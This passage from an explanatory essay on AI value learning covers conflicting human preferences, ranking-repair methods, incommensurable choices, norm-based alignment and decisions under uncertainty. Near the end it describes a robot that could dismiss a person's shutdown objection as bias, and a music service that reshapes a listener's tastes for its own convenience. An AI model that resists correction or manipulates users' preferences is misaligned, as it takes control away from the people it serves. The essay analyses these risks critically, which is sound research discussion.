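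The case of SuperReasoner suggests that knowing more may not be enough to resolve a conflict of values. The result could also depend on what a person learns first and whom she talks to. A smoker who spent a year reflecting among former smokers might conclude that she should quit, while a year among people who live for the moment might leave her content to keep smoking. Yudkowsky anticipated that people might still contradict themselves after extrapolation, and he wanted the system to act where their extrapolated wishes agree. He meant the wishes of humanity as a whole, but the same rule could apply to the different people that one person might become. The rule is a reasonable safeguard, but it leaves open the conflicts that extrapolation fails to resolve, much as Bernheim and Rangel's rule does at $5.

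### Repairing a ranking by formula

A system could look for the consistent ranking closest to the preferences someone already has, without considering what she would want on reflection. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* compares ways of doing this. One method changes as few of her preferences as possible. For the three cups of coffee, reversing any one preference breaks the cycle, so there are three equally good repairs, each with a different cup at the top. Another method, HodgeRank, gives each option a score so that the differences between scores match her preferences as closely as possible. It gives all three cups the same score, which implies that she doesn't care which she gets.

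Ties like the first are common. Across all possible patterns of preference among five options, including patterns with gaps, there are about nine tied smallest repairs on average, and only one pattern in ten has a single best repair. Holding a vote among the tied rankings, with two points for a first place and one for a second, does not break the tie in the coffee example, because each cup comes first once and second once.

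A method that gives a unique answer may still give a bad one. Suppose a woman prefers calling her sister to watching television. She prefers television to tidying up or exercising, but prefers both tidying up and exercising to making the call. These preferences form two cycles, and the smallest repair is to reverse her preference for the call over television, which breaks both. Television then comes first and the call last. HodgeRank also puts television first and the call last if all her preferences count equally, but it puts the call first if her preference for the call over television counts as three times as strong as each of the others. The answer therefore depends on the strength of each preference, which a list of her pairwise preferences does not include.

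People also state preferences as general rules, such as wanting white wine when there is fish, and one rule can settle many comparisons. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, study conflicts among such rules when they come from several parties, such as travellers who want an airport near the city centre and residents who want it far away. They show that discarding the fewest rules and disturbing the fewest comparisons are different goals. In their small example with five rules, removing either of two pairs resolves the conflict, but only one of these removals keeps the most comparisons intact. In their experiments, discarding the fewest rules was a good compromise between the two goals. Both problems are NP-complete, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly.

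Some of these difficulties have no technical solution. In notes on repairing individual preferences, niplav (2023) reports that two of seven criteria for judging repair methods are incompatible with each other. Someone has to decide which of the two to give up, and a person's inconsistent preferences may not be enough to determine that choice.

### Choices that reveal no preference

All these repairs assume that a person should end up with a complete ranking. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. He could learn that he would be a little more useful as a soldier and still be just as torn, much as an extra penny did not settle the woman's choice between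 pepperoni and mushroom.

If he then joins up, his choice does not show that he preferred to fight all along. In Wang's view, people can resolve a hard choice by deliberating and form a new preference without learning any new facts. A value learner that gives every option one number would instead treat the choice as evidence of a preference he already had, and might use that preference to predict what he wants for his mother.

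Wang argues that current AI agents cannot recognise such cases because they work by optimising. An agent that adds its objectives into a single score must rank any two options or treat them as equal. An agent can instead list every option that no other beats on all its objectives at once. But Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be on that list, since each does better on one objective. The list shows a trade-off but not whether the person finds it hard.

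Some philosophers reply that every hard choice has a better option, and that we just don't know which it is. Behaviour would not settle this dispute. The mug owner refuses both $5 and $5.10, which looks like a gap in her preferences, but someone who hates bad deals would also refuse both.

The distinction can still be useful when the person tells the system that she is torn. Wang would let someone torn between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona pick arbitrarily, but thinks a coin toss is inappropriate for Sartre's student. An assistant could choose the holiday at random and leave a decision about someone's mother to that person. But a system can't always hand a decision back. A self-driving car has to balance safety against progress many times a minute, and engineers choose the weights in advance.

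### Norms in place of preferences

If preferences are incomplete and change with context, perhaps a system should not aim to satisfy them at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people a system affects negotiate standards suited to its social role, and that the system be aligned with those standards. They would still let systems learn reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, but a general-purpose assistant would follow the norms of a good assistant.

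These norms could settle what to do with the mug without anyone finding out what it is worth. A good household assistant does not sell its employer's belongings without permission, so it would not accept the $5 offer on its own authority. Human professions often work this way. For example, a pharmacist can refuse to dispense a dangerous quantity of a drug without a theory of what the customer really wants.

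The norms for the smoker's case are less clear. One possible norm is that a good assistant buys the cigarettes she orders, and another is that it reminds her of her plan to quit. People negotiating these norms would probably argue about which of her wishes deserves respect, so they would face the original question again. But they could agree on a workable compromise, such as reminding her once and then buying the cigarettes, while still disagreeing about her values. That would be a substantial gain, because people can inspect and revise a public rule more easily than a learned reward function. However, a norm most people accept could serve an unusual person badly.

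In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment researchers have hardly discussed what values are. They read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They worry that this reduces complex, culturally specific ideas to binary choices, and that replacing human judges with language models will leave people with fewer ways to dispute the result.

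The sample probably exaggerates how dominant preferences are. The researchers drew it from papers published by 2024 that cited at least one of four influential works on training models with human feedback, so they were likely to find preference data. A paper can also use preferences sensibly without defining values, just as a doctor can use a thermometer without a theory of health. But the doctor knows that a patient with a normal temperature may still be ill. If the field has no account of value beyond preference, it has no comparable way to notice when satisfying preferences has gone wrong.

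### Acting before the conflict is settled

A system does not have to choose one of these theories before it does anything. It could keep several explanations of a person's choices in mind, ask questions, and avoid steps that it cannot undo. Suppose it thinks that a woman's mug is equally likely to be worth $3 or $7 to her, and someone offers $5:

| | If the mug is worth $3 | If it is worth $7 | Average |
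|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | Gains $2 | Loses $2 | $0 |
| Keep | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Find out, then decide | Gains $2 | $0 | Gains $1 |

Finding out is worth up to $1 of her time. If the system were already 90% sure that the mug was worth $3, selling at once would gain $1.60 on average and finding out first would gain $1.80, so asking would be worth only 20 cents. An assistant that reasoned like this would ask her only about important or doubtful matters.

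However, asking whether she wants to sell the mug would not help the system distinguish between the two explanations, because she would refuse $5 under either. With her permission, it could put the mug in a cupboard for a month and see whether she misses it. This is easy to reverse and might show whether her attachment lasts, but the system would still have to assume that missing the mug is a good measure of its value.

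Averaging also requires a common scale. Dollars provide one for the mug, but suppose the smoker values the pleasure of smoking under one explanation of her behaviour and freedom from the habit under another. Her behaviour doesn't show how many units of pleasure equal one unit of freedom. If the designers use much larger numbers for the values in one explanation, that explanation will dominate the average even when it is improbable.

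Uncertainty about what people want can also give a system a reason to defer to them. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a simple game in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person decides rationally and the robot is unsure what she wants, it does best to let her decide. This reason weakens as her decisions become less reliable. That is worrying for someone with conflicting preferences, because a system that has a model of her biases could dismiss her objection as another mistake. Designers could make deference a fixed rule instead, but the system would then also obey decisions she later regrets.

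Avoiding irreversible steps matters more for a mug that belonged to the owner's grandmother than for one that any shop sells. But waiting can also have irreversible effects. If the smoker goes on smoking while the system finds out whether she wants to quit, some of the damage to her health will be permanent.

Even with more evidence, the designers would still have to decide which explanations to consider and how probable each is at the start. Explanations that fit all of the person's behaviour equally well will keep whatever relative odds the designers gave them. She could help by setting some rules herself, for instance by telling the system to hold her to the plans she makes on Sunday. That would often be the best available solution, and it respects her more than a rule from the designers would. However, the rule would then depend on what she prefers on Sunday, and on Thursday she may want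 to change it.

### Preferences that the system changes

A system that learns what a person wants may also change what she wants. Suppose a music service can satisfy a listener's taste for jazz fairly well, or gradually turn her into a fan of pop, which it can supply perfectly. The change would be a loss by her present tastes but a gain by her later ones. If the service's goal is to maximise her satisfaction at each moment, changing her tastes can help the service meet that goal.

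In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. They found that each either allowed influence that people would object to or made the system too cautious. For example, judging everything by a listener's present tastes would stop a music service from steering her towards pop for its own convenience. It would also give the service no reason to play her unfamiliar music that she would dislike at first and love a year later.
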